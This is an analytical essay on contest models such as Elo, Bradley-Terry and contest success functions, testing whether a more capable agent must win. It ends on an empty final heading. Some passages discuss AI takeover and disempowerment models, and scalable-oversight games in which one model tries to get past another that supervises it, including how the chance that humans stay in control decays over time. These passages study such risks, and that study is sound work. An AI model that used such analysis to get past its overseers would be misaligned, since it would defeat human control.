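# Whether the more capable agent inevitably wins: contest models built on ability scores

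## Ability scores, link functions and what "inevitably wins" can mean

A contest model gives each competitor a number for its ability and uses two such numbers to calculate the probability that one competitor beats the other. Chess federations use contest models to rate players, economists use them to study lobbying, and biologists use them to reconstruct the pecking orders of animals. AI researchers use them to rank AI systems and, more recently, to reason about what would happen if one system, or one country's AI programme, were far more capable than its rivals. Some conclude that the more capable side inevitably wins. Whether that follows depends on the model's formula and on what "inevitably wins" means, since the phrase covers several different claims.

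### From a gap to a probability

An ability score is a single number for how capable an agent is. The link function is the formula that turns the gap, which is the difference between two agents' scores, into a probability of winning. Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, list the conditions that a link function normally meets. It rises with the gap, because a better competitor is by definition one with a higher chance of winning. The two competitors' chances add up to 1, so each has a chance of 1/2 when their scores are equal. The probability approaches 1 as a competitor's advantage grows towards infinity, and 0 as its disadvantage does.

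Many curves meet these conditions. By far the most popular is the logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S. In chess it takes this form:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the gap and p is the probability that the player with the first score wins. Chess players call the formula the Elo formula, after Arpad Elo, the physicist who designed the United States Chess Federation's rating system, and they measure ability in Elo points. With a gap of 0 the power of ten equals 1, so p is 1/2. At 100 points the power of ten is about 0.56 and p is 1/1.56, or 64%. At 400 points it is 0.1 and p is 1/1.1, or 91%. At 800 points, roughly the gap between the best human players and the strongest chess programs according to the University at Buffalo course notes *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), it is 0.01 and p is 99%. Going from 400 to 800 points adds only eight percentage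 points to the favourite's chance of winning, but it cuts the underdog's chance from 1 in 11 to 1 in 101.

Because chess has draws, the formula gives an expected score, p, in which a draw counts as half a win, rather than the probability of winning. Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019), in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*, showed that Elo's method fits the assumption that the favourite wins with probability p squared, loses with probability (1 − p) squared, and draws the rest. They consider this too rigid for real sports and propose an adjustable version. Under the original assumption, when the rating gap is small, about half the games are drawn and the favourite wins fewer than half, as the table shows. The table also gives the official figures from the rating regulations of FIDE (2023), the world chess federation.

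| Gap in Elo points | Expected score of the stronger player | Same, in the table of FIDE | Win / draw / loss, on the assumption of Szczecinski and Djebbi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | .50 | 25% / 50% / 25% |
| 100 | 64.0% | .64 | 41% / 46% / 13% |
| 400 | 90.9% | .92 | 83% / 17% / 1% |
| 800 | 99.0% | 1.0 | 98% / 2% / 0.01% |

A player who is 100 points better wins about three times as often as he loses, but he wins fewer than half of his games because many are draws.

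Ability scores are estimated from past results. After each game, a player's rating changes by a constant K times the difference between the actual and expected score. With K at 10, the value for players who have reached 2400, a favourite with an expected score of 91% gains 0.9 points for a win and loses 9.1 for a defeat. The zero of the scale is arbitrary, since adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating changes no prediction. The unit is also arbitrary. FIFA, the football federation, uses 600 where chess uses 400, so a 400-point gap means an expected score of 82% on its scale, compared with 91% in chess. Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, compared his scale to Fahrenheit and Celsius in this respect, since differences are meaningful but a player rated 2000 is not twice as good as one rated 1000.

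### Odds and the Bradley-Terry model

The odds of winning are the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing, so a 75% chance is odds of 3 to 1. The University at Buffalo's *Chess Ratings* (2024) explains odds as a fair bet, in which someone backing a player with a 75% chance has to stake three dollars to win one. In the Elo formula, the odds equal 10^(d/400) for a rating lead of d points, so every 400 points multiply them by ten. A lead of 200 points gives odds of about 3.16 to 1, or close to a 76% chance. Elo chose this scale because the American federation already sorted its players into classes 200 points wide, and he wanted a lead of one class to mean roughly three chances in four.

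Odds make it easy to see that another famous formula is the same one in different clothes. In the Bradley-Terry model each competitor has a positive number called its strength, and the probability that A beats B is

p = a / (a + b)

where a and b are the two strengths. A competitor of strength 3 beats one of strength 1 in three contests out of four, because the odds of winning equal the ratio of the strengths. To get from Elo points to strengths, divide the rating by 400 and raise ten to that power. Players rated 1900 and 1500 then have strengths in the ratio 10 to 1, and 10/(10 + 1) is the 91% of the table. The ratio of strengths and the gap between ability scores carry the same information, and a logarithm converts one into the other.

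*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about two dozen ways of deriving the formula. One is based on a game that ends with the first goal. If two teams score at random moments, one averaging three goals an hour and the other one, the better team scores first three times out of four. Another route, which the statistician I. J. Good took in 1955, assumes that odds multiply along a chain of opponents, so if A is a 3 to 1 favourite over B, and B is a 2 to 1 favourite over C, then A must be a 6 to 1 favourite over C. That rule alone produces the Bradley-Terry model. It conveniently lets us predict the result between two players who have never met, but it is a strong assumption because it rules out cycles in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

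### Where the models came from

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone published his version in 1927, while studying how people compare things. He supposed that the perceived strength of each item varies randomly around a true value, and that people prefer whichever item looks stronger at that moment. In sport, this corresponds to players having good and bad days. Thurstone assumed that the variation follows the normal distribution (the bell curve), which gives a slightly different link function from the logistic one. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two usually fit data about equally well.

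The mathematician Ernst Zermelo devised what is now called the Bradley-Terry model at almost the same time, for chess tournaments. Hamilton and colleagues date his paper to 1928, Jerdee and Newman to 1929. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered the model in 1952 without knowing of his work. Elo began his work in 1959 as chairman of a committee that reviewed the American chess ratings. The American federation adopted his system in 1960 and FIDE in 1970. According to ChessBase India's *The origin and accuracy of Elo rating*, Elo originally assumed a bell curve, as Thurstone had. The official chess table still fits that curve, which is why it gives an expected score of .92 for a 400-point rating lead, where the logistic formula gives .91. Elo thought his system suited any activity in which individuals or teams compete in pairs.

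Economists arrived at a similar formula by studying lobbying. In work published in 1980, Gordon Tullock modelled rivals who spend money to win a prize such as a government licence. Each rival's chance of winning is its spending raised to some power, divided by the sum of all rivals' spending raised to the same power. This is an example of a contest success function, which is any formula that turns contestants' efforts or strengths into probabilities of winning. Such a function may depend on the ratio of two contestants' strengths or on the difference between them. Contestants in Tullock's model choose how much to spend, whereas a chess rating summarizes a player's past results.

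The opponent can be a test question instead of an agent. In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed a model of examinations in which each question has a difficulty score on the same scale as the candidates' ability. The chance of a correct answer is the logistic curve applied to ability minus difficulty, so a candidate whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. Hamilton and colleagues point out that this is the Bradley-Terry model with the question's difficulty in place of the opponent's strength.

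AI researchers have taken the analogy literally. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark on which AI agents trace a fault in data to its root cause, treats each attempt as a match between the agent and the task. The agent wins only if its diagnosis is correct and backed by sufficient evidence. A correct diagnosis without that evidence counts as a win for the task's generator. Ratings start at 1500 by convention, and different agents' ratings are directly comparable only if the tasks, tools, prompts and budgets were the same. An ability score from such a test therefore describes an agent's performance on a particular pool of tasks, which is narrower than the word "ability" suggests.

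### Four claims in one phrase

Someone who holds that the more capable agent inevitably wins may mean any of the following:

- it wins more often than not;
- it is certain to win a given contest;
- its chance of winning tends to 1 as the gap grows;
- it prevails in the end over a series of contests.

At least where draws are impossible, the agent with the higher score wins more often than not almost by definition, because the scores come from wins and losses. That agent can still lose many games. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a program for an online strategy game that held first place in all ten weekly standings during its deployment and came first under every rating method the researchers tried. Although it was clearly the strongest player there, it won 946 of its 1,147 games (82.5%), and 69.6% of its games against the highest-rated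 band of human players.

Certainty in a single contest is a far stronger claim, and the Elo formula never yields it. Ten to any finite power is greater than zero, so p stays below 1. A sure win would require an infinite score, which only an "omnipotent player" has in the University at Buffalo notes. ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* gives a grandmaster rated 2650 an expected score of exactly 100% against an opponent rated 1900, but only because the official table rounds to two decimal places. The bell curve behind the table gives about 99.6% at that gap, and the logistic formula gives 98.7%. Under the rules, the grandmaster would still lose five rating points for a draw and ten for a loss. A perfect record wouldn't establish certainty either. When a player has won every game, FIDE calls the rating difference "necessarily indeterminate" and enters a notional 800.

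When a model makes the stronger side certain to win at a finite gap in ability, it is usually because the modeller has removed chance. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries competing to build superintelligence, with a logistic contest function and a parameter for technological uncertainty. As that parameter goes to zero, even the smallest advantage in capability becomes a sure win. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) models the struggle between a movement that defends humans and one that would replace them with AI. It has a similar parameter, which ranges from giving both sides even chances in a battle to guaranteeing that the stronger side wins. In both models, changing the parameter can make the outcome certain without any change in the contestants' abilities.

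On the logistic curve, the stronger side's chance of winning tends to 1 as the ability gap grows, a property called asymptotic dominance, but only because the curve's users require it. Jerdee and Newman list it among their conditions for a link function, then drop it in a version with a luck floor, a chance of winning that the weaker side keeps however large the gap becomes. Hamilton and colleagues also include it among the requirements from which they show that the Bradley-Terry formula is the simplest possible. Citing the formula as evidence that overwhelming ability guarantees victory is therefore circular. Even where the property holds, it describes only a limit, so it can't give the chance of winning at a particular gap unless we know how many points separate the two sides.

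A series of contests can turn a slight edge into near-certainty. Hamilton and colleagues show that if two players meet repeatedly until one is ahead by r wins, the odds of winning the series are the odds of winning a single game raised to the power r. A player who wins 60% of single games, a gap of about 70 Elo points, wins 88% of series that require a lead of five and 98% of series that require a lead of ten. In Elo terms, requiring a lead of ten is equivalent to multiplying the gap by ten. The result assumes that the games are independent and that neither player improves during the series.

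Which player benefits from repetition depends on how the series ends. If the weaker player needs to succeed only once, repetition favours it. A player rated 800 points higher than its opponent has a 99% chance of winning each game, but a slightly less than 50% chance of winning 70 in a row.

The distinction between these claims matters to forecasters of advanced AI. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft from the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the premise that superintelligences acting on their own would be so much more capable than existing actors that they would shape the future more or less alone. That conclusion requires more than the abler side winning most of the time. Suppose one AI system stands 400 points above its strongest rival in whatever contest matters. If a single encounter decides everything, the rival has one chance in eleven, which is not negligible given the stakes. If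 the two sides compete for years and either can recover from a setback, the leader is close to certain to win eventually. If a single breach is fatal to the leader, it has less than an even chance of surviving eight attacks.

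## When a growing gap makes victory certain, and when it does not

In the usual models, the underdog's chance of winning shrinks towards zero as the ability gap grows. A lead of 400 Elo points, for example, leaves the weaker side one chance in eleven. Modellers build this result in when they choose the link function. Fairly ordinary changes to the contest, such as adding some luck or requiring the favourite to win many times in a row, can remove it.

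### The limit is an assumption

Holý and Černý (2026), in *Score-Driven Rating System for Sports*, set the same three conditions for a link function as Jerdee and Newman. The function must rise with the gap, the two sides' chances must add up to 1, and the stronger side's chance must tend to 1 as the gap grows without limit. The last condition is asymptotic dominance. A curve can be increasing and symmetric without meeting it. For example, if the curve climbs from 5% to 95% and flattens out there, the weaker side keeps at least a 5% chance however far behind it falls. *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems* (2024) introduces the link only as "a given increasing odd function" with values between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win), a description the flattened curve also fits.

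Modellers tend to justify the limit with reasons that already contain it. Szczecinski and Djebbi impose it, which lets them use a cumulative distribution function as the link. Such a function gives the probability that a random quantity falls below a chosen value, so it runs from 0 to 1 by definition. In Thurstone's model, the random quantity is the difference between the two players' form on the day. If form varies by the same amount however unequal the players are, a large enough gap will outweigh that variation. The argument fails if the variation grows along with the gap.

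Hamilton and colleagues derive the logistic curve from I. J. Good's rule that odds multiply along a chain of opponents. The same rule implies that the stronger player's chance of winning approaches certainty as the gap grows. If each player on a ladder is a 3 to 1 favourite over the next one down, the top player is a 9 to 1 favourite over someone two rungs below and a 59,049 to 1 favourite over someone ten rungs below. A longer ladder pushes the odds as high as we like. Under the flattened curve, the odds can never exceed 19 to 1, so the rule must fail somewhere on the ladder. Accepting that odds always multiply therefore rules out a luck floor.

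There are also reasons for choosing the logistic curve that are unrelated to enormous gaps. Holý and Černý report that it replaced the bell curve only because it is easy to compute and close to the original. They add their own reason, which concerns how Elo's method corrects the ratings after each game. The correction is a simple multiple of the difference between the actual and expected result, and only with the logistic curve does it move the ratings in the direction that improves the model's fit fastest. They also warn that the win probabilities may not hold in reality, although they can be checked against results.

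Even where the limit holds, the Elo formula never gives certainty at a finite gap. Once the gap is large, each further 400 points divides the weaker agent's chance of winning by about ten. That chance is roughly one in a thousand at 1,200 points and one in a million at 2,400. Someone who chooses an acceptable risk can calculate the gap needed to reach it.

### Contests with a luck floor

Jerdee and Newman drop the condition on the limits by squeezing the logistic curve vertically. Their formula is

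f(s) = a/2 + (1 − a) / (1 + e^(−s))

Here s is the gap, measured in units of about 174 Elo points, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that Jerdee and Newman call luck. The formula can be read as a mixture of two games. With probability a the players toss a coin, and otherwise they play a game of skill that follows the Bradley-Terry model. At a = 0 the result depends on skill alone, and Jerdee and Newman suggest chess as an example, since an infinitely good player may win every time. At a = 1 the result is pure chance, as in roulette. Poker and backgammon lie in between.

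With a = 0.1, one game in ten is a coin toss, and the weaker player wins half of those, so its chance of winning never falls below 5%. The table compares this case with the ordinary curve.

| Gap in Elo points | Weaker side's chance, logistic curve | Weaker side's chance, luck floor with a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 400 | 9.1% | 13.2% |
| 800 | 1.0% | 5.9% |
| 1,200 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
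| 2,000 | 0.001% | 5.0% |

Once the gap passes about 800 points, extra ability barely raises the favourite's chance of winning. But the two curves are hard to tell apart at the gaps where most games are played. At 100 points, the favourite's chance is 64% on the logistic curve and 63% on the curve with the floor, so records of evenly matched games are little help in predicting very uneven ones.

Underdogs also win under the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, but Jerdee and Newman don't count those wins as luck, because enough ability would eliminate them. The distinction matters when a model has a setting for "randomness". In *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, the odds in a battle equal the ratio of the two forces raised to the power 1/R, where R is the randomness parameter. Raising R from 1 to 2 replaces the odds by their square root, so a 400-point gap has the effect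 of a 200-point gap. The stronger side can restore its original odds by doubling its lead, but no lead can overcome a luck floor. Making the curve steeper doesn't remove the floor either. Jerdee and Newman show that in the extreme case the curve becomes a step, and with a = 0.1 any advantage, however large, then gives a 95% chance of winning.

Both kinds of randomness also appear in work on training AI systems from human choices. A person compares two outputs, and the researchers treat the outputs as contestants whose scores represent how good they are. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a "rationality coefficient", which sets how closely the person's choices follow the scores. It also describes an alternative from Christiano and colleagues (2017), who assumed that the person follows the score-based curve in 90% of cases and otherwise chooses at random.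 This is Jerdee and Newman's formula with a = 0.1, so the person picks the worse output at least 5% of the time, however large the gap in scores.

The formula treats a as a fixed property of the game. This suits backgammon, because skill cannot remove the dice. In an open-ended struggle, a more capable side might be able to avoid gambles or protect itself against accidents. If so, both a and the luck floor would fall as the gap grew. Someone who expects a luck floor between very unequal agents therefore needs to identify a source of chance that the stronger one cannot remove.

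### When more ability stops helping

Dominance can also fail because the gap itself stops growing. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, distinguish an agent's general ability from its skill at a particular game. They connect the two with a line that is flat, then rises, then is flat again:

- skill = E₁ when g is at most g₁;
- skill = E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g lies between g₁ and g₂;
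- skill = E₂ when g is at least g₂.

Here g is general ability and α is the number of points of skill that each extra point of general ability brings. Below g₁ the agent can't play at all, like a toddler at chess. Above g₂ it plays as well as the game allows, so more general ability doesn't help. For example, two perfect tic-tac-toe players always draw, however intelligent they are otherwise. Engels and colleagues call the line a "Double ReLU", and they acknowledge that its straight middle section is a simplification. A ReLU is a function common in neural networks that is flat up to a point and then rises in a straight line, and subtracting one from another gives the three pieces.

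Suppose that g₁ is 1000, g₂ is 1300 and α is 1. If an agent with a general score of 1100 meets one with 1300, the gap in skill is 200 points, and the ordinary Elo formula gives the stronger agent a 76% chance of winning. If the stronger agent scored 2300 instead, its general lead would be six times as large, but its skill at this game would be the same, so its chance would still be 76%. Against an opponent at 1300, it would have only an even chance. The link function's limits are unchanged, but they have no effect because the gap in skill can never exceed E₂ − E₁, which is 300 points here.

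Engels and colleagues tested the idea on a simple counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and the first to say "21" wins. A player who says 16 can always win, because the opponent must reply with a number from 17 to 20, which leaves 21 within reach. By the same reasoning, 11, 6 and 1 are also winning numbers. The first player can therefore open with 1 and then, on each turn, add five minus whatever the opponent just added. Once both players know this strategy, whoever starts wins, and more intelligence can't change the result.

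The researchers explained the rules to a range of language models, asked each to write a program that plays the game, and set the programs against one another. For general ability they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. As predicted, skill was low and flat among the weakest models, rose with general ability, and levelled off once models had found the optimal strategy. Some of the weaker models deviated substantially from this pattern. Engels and colleagues suspect this is because Arena ratings may reflect how much people like a model's answers as well as how capable it is. The models listed for the paper's experiments cover a narrow range, from 1103 to 1377 Arena points. In four further games, in which one model tried to get past another that was supervising it, how much skill rose with general ability varied by game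 and by side.

A ceiling can also enter a model through the way it measures ability. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, scores intelligence from 0 to 1, where 1 is a level beyond which more makes no material difference. The agents in this model make discoveries by testing one hypothesis after another. An agent with score β picks the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If r is the share of hypotheses that are productive, its chance of a productive pick is

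β + (1 − β)r

Suppose two agents have scores of 0.9 and 0.1, and one hypothesis in ten is productive. Their chances are 0.91 and 0.19, so the more intelligent agent advances 4.8 times as fast. As productive hypotheses become rarer, the ratio approaches but never exceeds 9, which is 0.9 divided by 0.1. Luuk's simulations of these two agents gave advantages of between 1.8 and 8.9 times, depending on the scenario. Raising the score from 0.9 to 1 increased speed by at most 12%. These figures describe the pace of discovery rather than the chance of beating a rival. They also depend on ending the scale at 1 and making every test take equally long for both agents, so they are no evidence that intelligence has such a ceiling in reality.

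Saturation protects the weaker side more if that side can also reach the ceiling. Many players can learn a small, solved game perfectly. Chess also has a ceiling, since perfect play exists in principle, but this does little to protect human players, who are far below the best programs. Markets, wars and scientific research have no known perfect strategy. The game of counting to 21 shows that saturation can occur in a contest between AI systems, but not how often it would.

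### Majorities and unbroken runs

The link function for a single game doesn't show how repetition changes the odds of winning overall. Suppose a match goes to whoever wins the most games, the games are independent, and the stronger side wins each one with probability 0.55, which corresponds to a lead of only 35 Elo points. Its chance of winning the match is 63% with 11 games, about 84% with 101, and 99.9% with 1,001. A side that wins 50.5% of its games has a tenth of that advantage and needs about a hundred times as many games to be as likely to win the match.

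A long match also reduces the effect of a luck floor, provided that luck affects each game independently. A side with a 95% chance of winning each game, the most the floor allows, loses a best-of-eleven match about six times in a million. If one accident can decide the entire match, such as an illness that lasts throughout, playing more games does not protect against it.

Repetition works against the stronger side when it has to win every time, as with the 800-point favourite who will probably fail to win 70 games in a row. If the weaker side has a chance q of winning each round, its chance of at least one win in n independent rounds is

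1 − (1 − q)^n

With q at 1%, the stronger side has about a 63% chance of losing at least once in 100 rounds. Another 400 points of ability would cut q to about 0.1% and the chance of a loss to just under 10%, but over 1,000 rounds that chance would again be about 63%. With a luck floor of 5%, the weaker side is more likely than not to win at least once in 14 rounds, however large the gap. Its chance is more than 99% over 100 rounds and approaches certainty as rounds are added.

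Engels and colleagues apply the same calculation to the control of advanced AI. If people must repeatedly succeed in keeping AI systems under control, and a single failure is permanent, the chance that they are still in control decays exponentially. With a 1% risk of failure once a month, that chance halves every 69 months, or a little under six years. Making each attempt safer or reducing how often the risk arises would lengthen this half-life. Engels and colleagues think policy and system design may be able to make the risk arise less often.

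The calculation assumes that the rounds are independent. If an attacker has a separate 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt, repeated attempts raise its overall chance of success. But the 1% may instead be the chance that the attacker has a method that works at all, in which case the risk is still 1% after a hundred attempts. Real contests may lie between these extremes, because attackers learn from failures and defenders repair weaknesses they discover. Multiplying out a single-round risk without knowing where it comes from can overstate the risk over a hundred rounds by a factor of more than sixty.

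### How much a side can afford to lose

Many contests end when one side has nothing left. The standard model is gambler's ruin, in which two players bet one coin per round until one of them has lost everything. Let p be the stronger side's chance of winning a round, m its starting stake and n the opponent's stake, and write ρ for (1 − p)/p. When p is above one half, the stronger side's chance of taking everything is

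(1 − ρ^m) / (1 − ρ^(m+n))

At p = 0.55, ρ is about 0.82. The table gives the stronger side's chance of taking everything for several stakes. The stronger side can't take everything from an opponent with unlimited coins, so in that case the figure is its chance of never going broke.

| Stronger side's stake | Opponent's stake | Stronger side's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 88% |
| 1 | 10 | 20% |
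| 1 | unlimited | 18% |
| 4 | unlimited | 55% |
| 10 | unlimited | 87% |
| 23 | unlimited | 99% |

When each side starts with 10 coins, the winner is the first to lead by ten rounds, and the stronger side does well. If the stronger side starts with only one coin, it usually loses, even though it is the favourite in every round, because losing the first round eliminates it. The opponent's reserves matter much less, since raising them from 10 coins to an unlimited supply lowers the stronger side's chance of winning by only one or two percentage points. A larger ability gap can make up for small reserves. With one coin against an opponent with unlimited coins, the stronger side's chance of survival is 1 − 10^(−d/400), where d is the Elo gap. This is 90% at 400 points and 99% at 800.

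*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics* uses the same formula for a conflict in which each side divides its total strength into parts. A side with more parts can absorb more defeats, but each part is weaker in battle. If one side has four times the total strength of the other and both are united, a single battle decides the conflict, and the stronger side wins 80% of the time. If the stronger side is split into fifteen parts, each part has only 4/15 of the strength of its united opponent. The formula then gives the weaker side a 73% chance of winning the whole conflict, even though losing the first battle would eliminate it. The model can also include a defender's advantage, which makes a side harder to beat once the fighting reaches its own territory. In this model, the winner depends on how each side organises its strength as well as on its total.

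### When winning makes further wins easier

In gambler's ruin the chances are the same in every round, whatever happened before. Elsewhere success brings more success, as when a popular website attracts links because many people have already seen it. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2014), in *Duration and Intensity of Cumulative Advantage Competitions*, study a simple model of this. Two agents, X and Y, begin with some wealth, and at each step one new unit of wealth arrives. X receives it with probability

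rX / (rX + Y)

where X and Y also stand for the agents' current wealth, and r is the ratio of their fitness, meaning their underlying skill. If X is 10% fitter and each begins with one unit, X has a 52% chance of getting the first new unit. If Y gets it instead, X's chance of getting the next one drops to 35%, and after a second unit for Y it is 27%. A little early luck easily outweighs a 10% difference in skill.

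The fitter agent nevertheless eventually takes the lead for good, with probability 1. Each unit of its wealth attracts new units at a higher rate, so it overtakes its rival as a small bank deposit with a higher interest rate overtakes a larger one. This can take a very long time. In this example, the less fit agent is still ahead about 35% of the time after a thousand steps, and more than a fifth of the time after a million. Jiang and colleagues call this the "struggle of the fittest".

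A contest lasts until the final tie, after which one agent leads forever. If one agent is 10% fitter and starts with one unit, the chance that the contest is still undecided after t steps falls no faster than about t^(−0.1). At that rate, waiting ten times as long reduces the chance by only a fifth. If the fitter agent starts with ten units instead, waiting ten times as long cuts the chance by a factor of eight to ten. The other agent's starting wealth doesn't affect this rate, but it does affect how likely a long contest is. Without cumulative advantage, when the fitter agent receives each unit with probability r/(r + 1), the chance falls exponentially, and its upper bound halves about every 300 steps.

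A slight difference in skill can make a long contest more likely than no difference would. When two agents are equally fit, one pulls ahead by chance and its lead soon becomes hard to reverse. When one is slightly fitter, the less fit agent still takes this chance lead in nearly half of cases, and the fitter one must then slowly overtake it. For agents that start with one unit each, Jiang and colleagues find that this effect lasts until the fitter agent is 50% fitter than its rival.

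The fitter agent's eventual success also depends on how strong the feedback is. In this model, an agent's pull on new wealth is proportional to the wealth it has. If the pull grew with the square of its wealth, the less fit agent would have a positive chance of receiving every new unit from the start, and the fitter agent might never catch up. A deadline can also let the less fit agent win. The agents in the model never go bankrupt and compete forever, so the fitter one always has time to recover. If a prize went to whoever was ahead after a thousand steps, the less fit agent would win it about one time in three.

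## How the choice of link function changes the answer

Many curves meet the usual conditions for a link function. The choice among them determines whether a forecast depends on the ratio of two strengths or the difference between them, and how fast the weaker side's chance of winning shrinks as the gap grows. Results from fairly even contests are seldom enough to determine either.

### Ratios and differences

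Economists who study conflict mostly use one of two contest success functions. In the ratio form, a side with strength x beats a side with strength y with probability

p = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

In the difference form, the probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − y)))

The positive numbers m and k set the contest's decisiveness, which is how steeply the probability of winning rises with a small advantage. With m = 1, the ratio form is the Bradley-Terry formula. A side with twice the other's strength wins 59% of the time at m = 1/2, 67% at m = 1, 80% at m = 2 and 97% at m = 5. According to *Contest Functions*, by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, the contest becomes a lottery that ignores strength as m falls to zero, while the stronger side always wins, even with a tiny lead, as m grows without limit.

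Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared the two forms. He had in mind lobbying, military combat, election campaigns, lawsuits, industrial disputes and sibling rivalry. He also pointed out that p can be a share of the prize instead of the chance of winning all of it. A p of 67% might then mean that the stronger side gets two thirds of a market and the weaker side keeps the other third.

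In the ratio form, a side with zero strength is certain to lose to any opponent with positive strength, but in the difference form with k = 1, it has a 12% chance of beating an opponent of strength 2.

In *Contest success functions*, Skaperdas (1996) worked out which general properties lead to each form. Both need independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the result between two contestants depends only on their own efforts. The ratio form follows if multiplying everyone's strength by the same number changes nothing, so that it doesn't matter whether we count spending in dollars or cents. The difference form follows if adding the same amount to everyone's strength changes nothing, as with chess ratings. *New contest success functions* (2014) describes a family of other formulas that satisfy a mixture of these last two properties.

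When strength can be counted, the choice between the ratio and difference forms is an empirical question. Suppose an army of 2,000 soldiers faces an army of 1,000. Under the ratio form, the larger army's chance of winning would be the same if the armies had 100,000 and 50,000 soldiers. Under the difference form, it would be the same if they had 101,000 and 100,000. The difference form's prediction is hard to believe, because a lead of 1,000 soldiers ought to matter less between huge armies.

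The table shows two rivals that start with strengths of 2 and 1. In the upper half, both strengths keep doubling, and in the lower half, both grow while the gap between them stays at 1.

| Strengths | Stronger side's chance, ratio form (m = 1) | Stronger side's chance, difference form (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 67% | 73% |
| 4 and 2 | 67% | 88% |
| 8 and 4 | 67% | 98% |
| 16 and 8 | 67% | 99.97% |
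| | | |
| 2 and 1 | 67% | 73% |
| 5 and 4 | 56% | 73% |
| 11 and 10 | 52% | 73% |
| 101 and 100 | 50.2% | 73% |

If both rivals' ability scores double every year, the leader's victory becomes almost certain within three years under the difference form but no more likely under the ratio form. If both scores grow while the gap between them stays constant, the ratio form makes the contest steadily more even, while the difference form leaves the odds unchanged. A forecaster could reach any of these conclusions by changing the link function or the growth assumption, without learning anything new about the rivals.

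Yet the two forms are the same curve. If X and Y are the natural logarithms of x and y, the ratio form becomes

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m(X − Y)))

As Jia and colleagues note, this is equivalent to the difference form, with m in place of k. The disagreement in the table is therefore about whether to put strengths or their logarithms into the formula. Mistakenly putting chess ratings into the ratio form would give a player rated 2800 a 54% chance against one rated 2400, instead of 91%.

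The same choice arises with any index of AI capability. Suppose two laboratories double their computing power every year, and one always has twice as much as the other. The gap between their ability scores stays constant if scores rise with the logarithm of computing power, but doubles every year if scores rise in proportion to computing power. We need evidence on how computing power affects results to say which scale is right.

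Both forms also treat the two sides alike, so equal strengths give equal chances. Jia and colleagues describe a version that drops this assumption by multiplying each side's strength by a weight. In a lawsuit, for example, the side arguing for the truth may find evidence more easily for the same money. If the weaker side's weight is three times the stronger side's, then with strengths of 1 and 2 and m = 1, the weaker side wins with probability 3/(3 + 2), or 60%, so comparing strengths alone would give the wrong favourite.

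### Deriving the curve from noise

One way to justify a link function is to describe how the contest works. In Thurstone's account, each side's performance is its ability plus random noise, and the better performance wins. The shape of the noise determines the link function. In the standard results that Jia and colleagues review, normally distributed noise gives the bell-curve link function that Thurstone and Elo used, and noise with a Gumbel distribution gives an exactly logistic one. The Gumbel distribution describes the largest of many random values, such as the highest flood in a century.

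Noise can multiply strength instead of adding to ability. Hirshleifer and Riley showed in 1992 that multiplying each side's strength by an exponentially distributed random factor gives the ratio form with m = 1. Jia later showed that in contests with more than two sides, the noise must be inverse exponential to give the ratio form. The logarithm of that noise has a Gumbel distribution, so this is the logistic result on another scale.

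Other kinds of noise give quite different curves. The Cauchy distribution looks like a bell curve, but its extreme values are so common that it has no average. With Cauchy noise the link function is

p = 1/2 + arctan(d/s)/π

where d is the gap and s sets the scale. At the other extreme, performance may never stray more than a fixed distance from ability. Once the gap is more than twice that distance, the stronger side cannot lose. Certainty at a finite gap is therefore possible without removing chance altogether, provided that chance has a hard limit.

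Another derivation of the ratio form comes from research tournaments, in which firms compete to produce the best innovation. Fullerton and McAfee (1999) modelled these tournaments, and Jia and colleagues describe how Baye and Hoppe extended the work in 2003. Each firm pays for a number of independent experiments. Each experiment produces an idea whose value is drawn at random from the same distribution, and the firm with the best idea wins. If one firm runs 20 experiments and another runs 10, each of the 30 ideas is equally likely to be the best, so the first firm's chance of winning is 20/30. In general, a firm that runs x experiments against a rival's y wins with probability x/(x + y). This is the ratio form with m = 1, and it holds for any distribution of values, provided ties are impossible.

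The result applies to a side that makes more attempts, but not to one whose attempts are better. Suppose two agents make the same number of attempts, and the stronger agent's are better by a fixed amount on average. Let the amount be just enough for it to win 75% of the time when each makes one attempt. If each instead makes 100 attempts and enters its best, the answer depends on the noise:

- with normal noise, the stronger agent's chance rises to about 94%;
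- with Gumbel noise, it stays at 75%;
- with Cauchy noise, it falls to about 52%.

Normal noise rarely produces extreme values, so each agent's best attempt varies less than a single attempt, and the difference in quality shows more clearly. With Cauchy noise, the luck in the best of 100 attempts is usually much larger than the difference in quality. Depending on the noise, giving both agents more attempts can therefore help the more capable one, help the weaker one or make no difference.

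Deriving a formula in this way shows which assumptions it needs, but not whether a real contest meets them. Corchón and Dahm (2010), whose work Jia and colleagues review, imagined a judge who awards a prize on grounds that the contestants can't fully observe. With two contestants, a suitable choice of the judge's preferences can produce any contest success function that meets a few mild conditions, such as that a side's chance of winning approaches certainty as its effort grows without limit. Because almost any curve can be derived, a derivation is weak evidence for a particular curve.

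### How fast the weaker side's chance disappears

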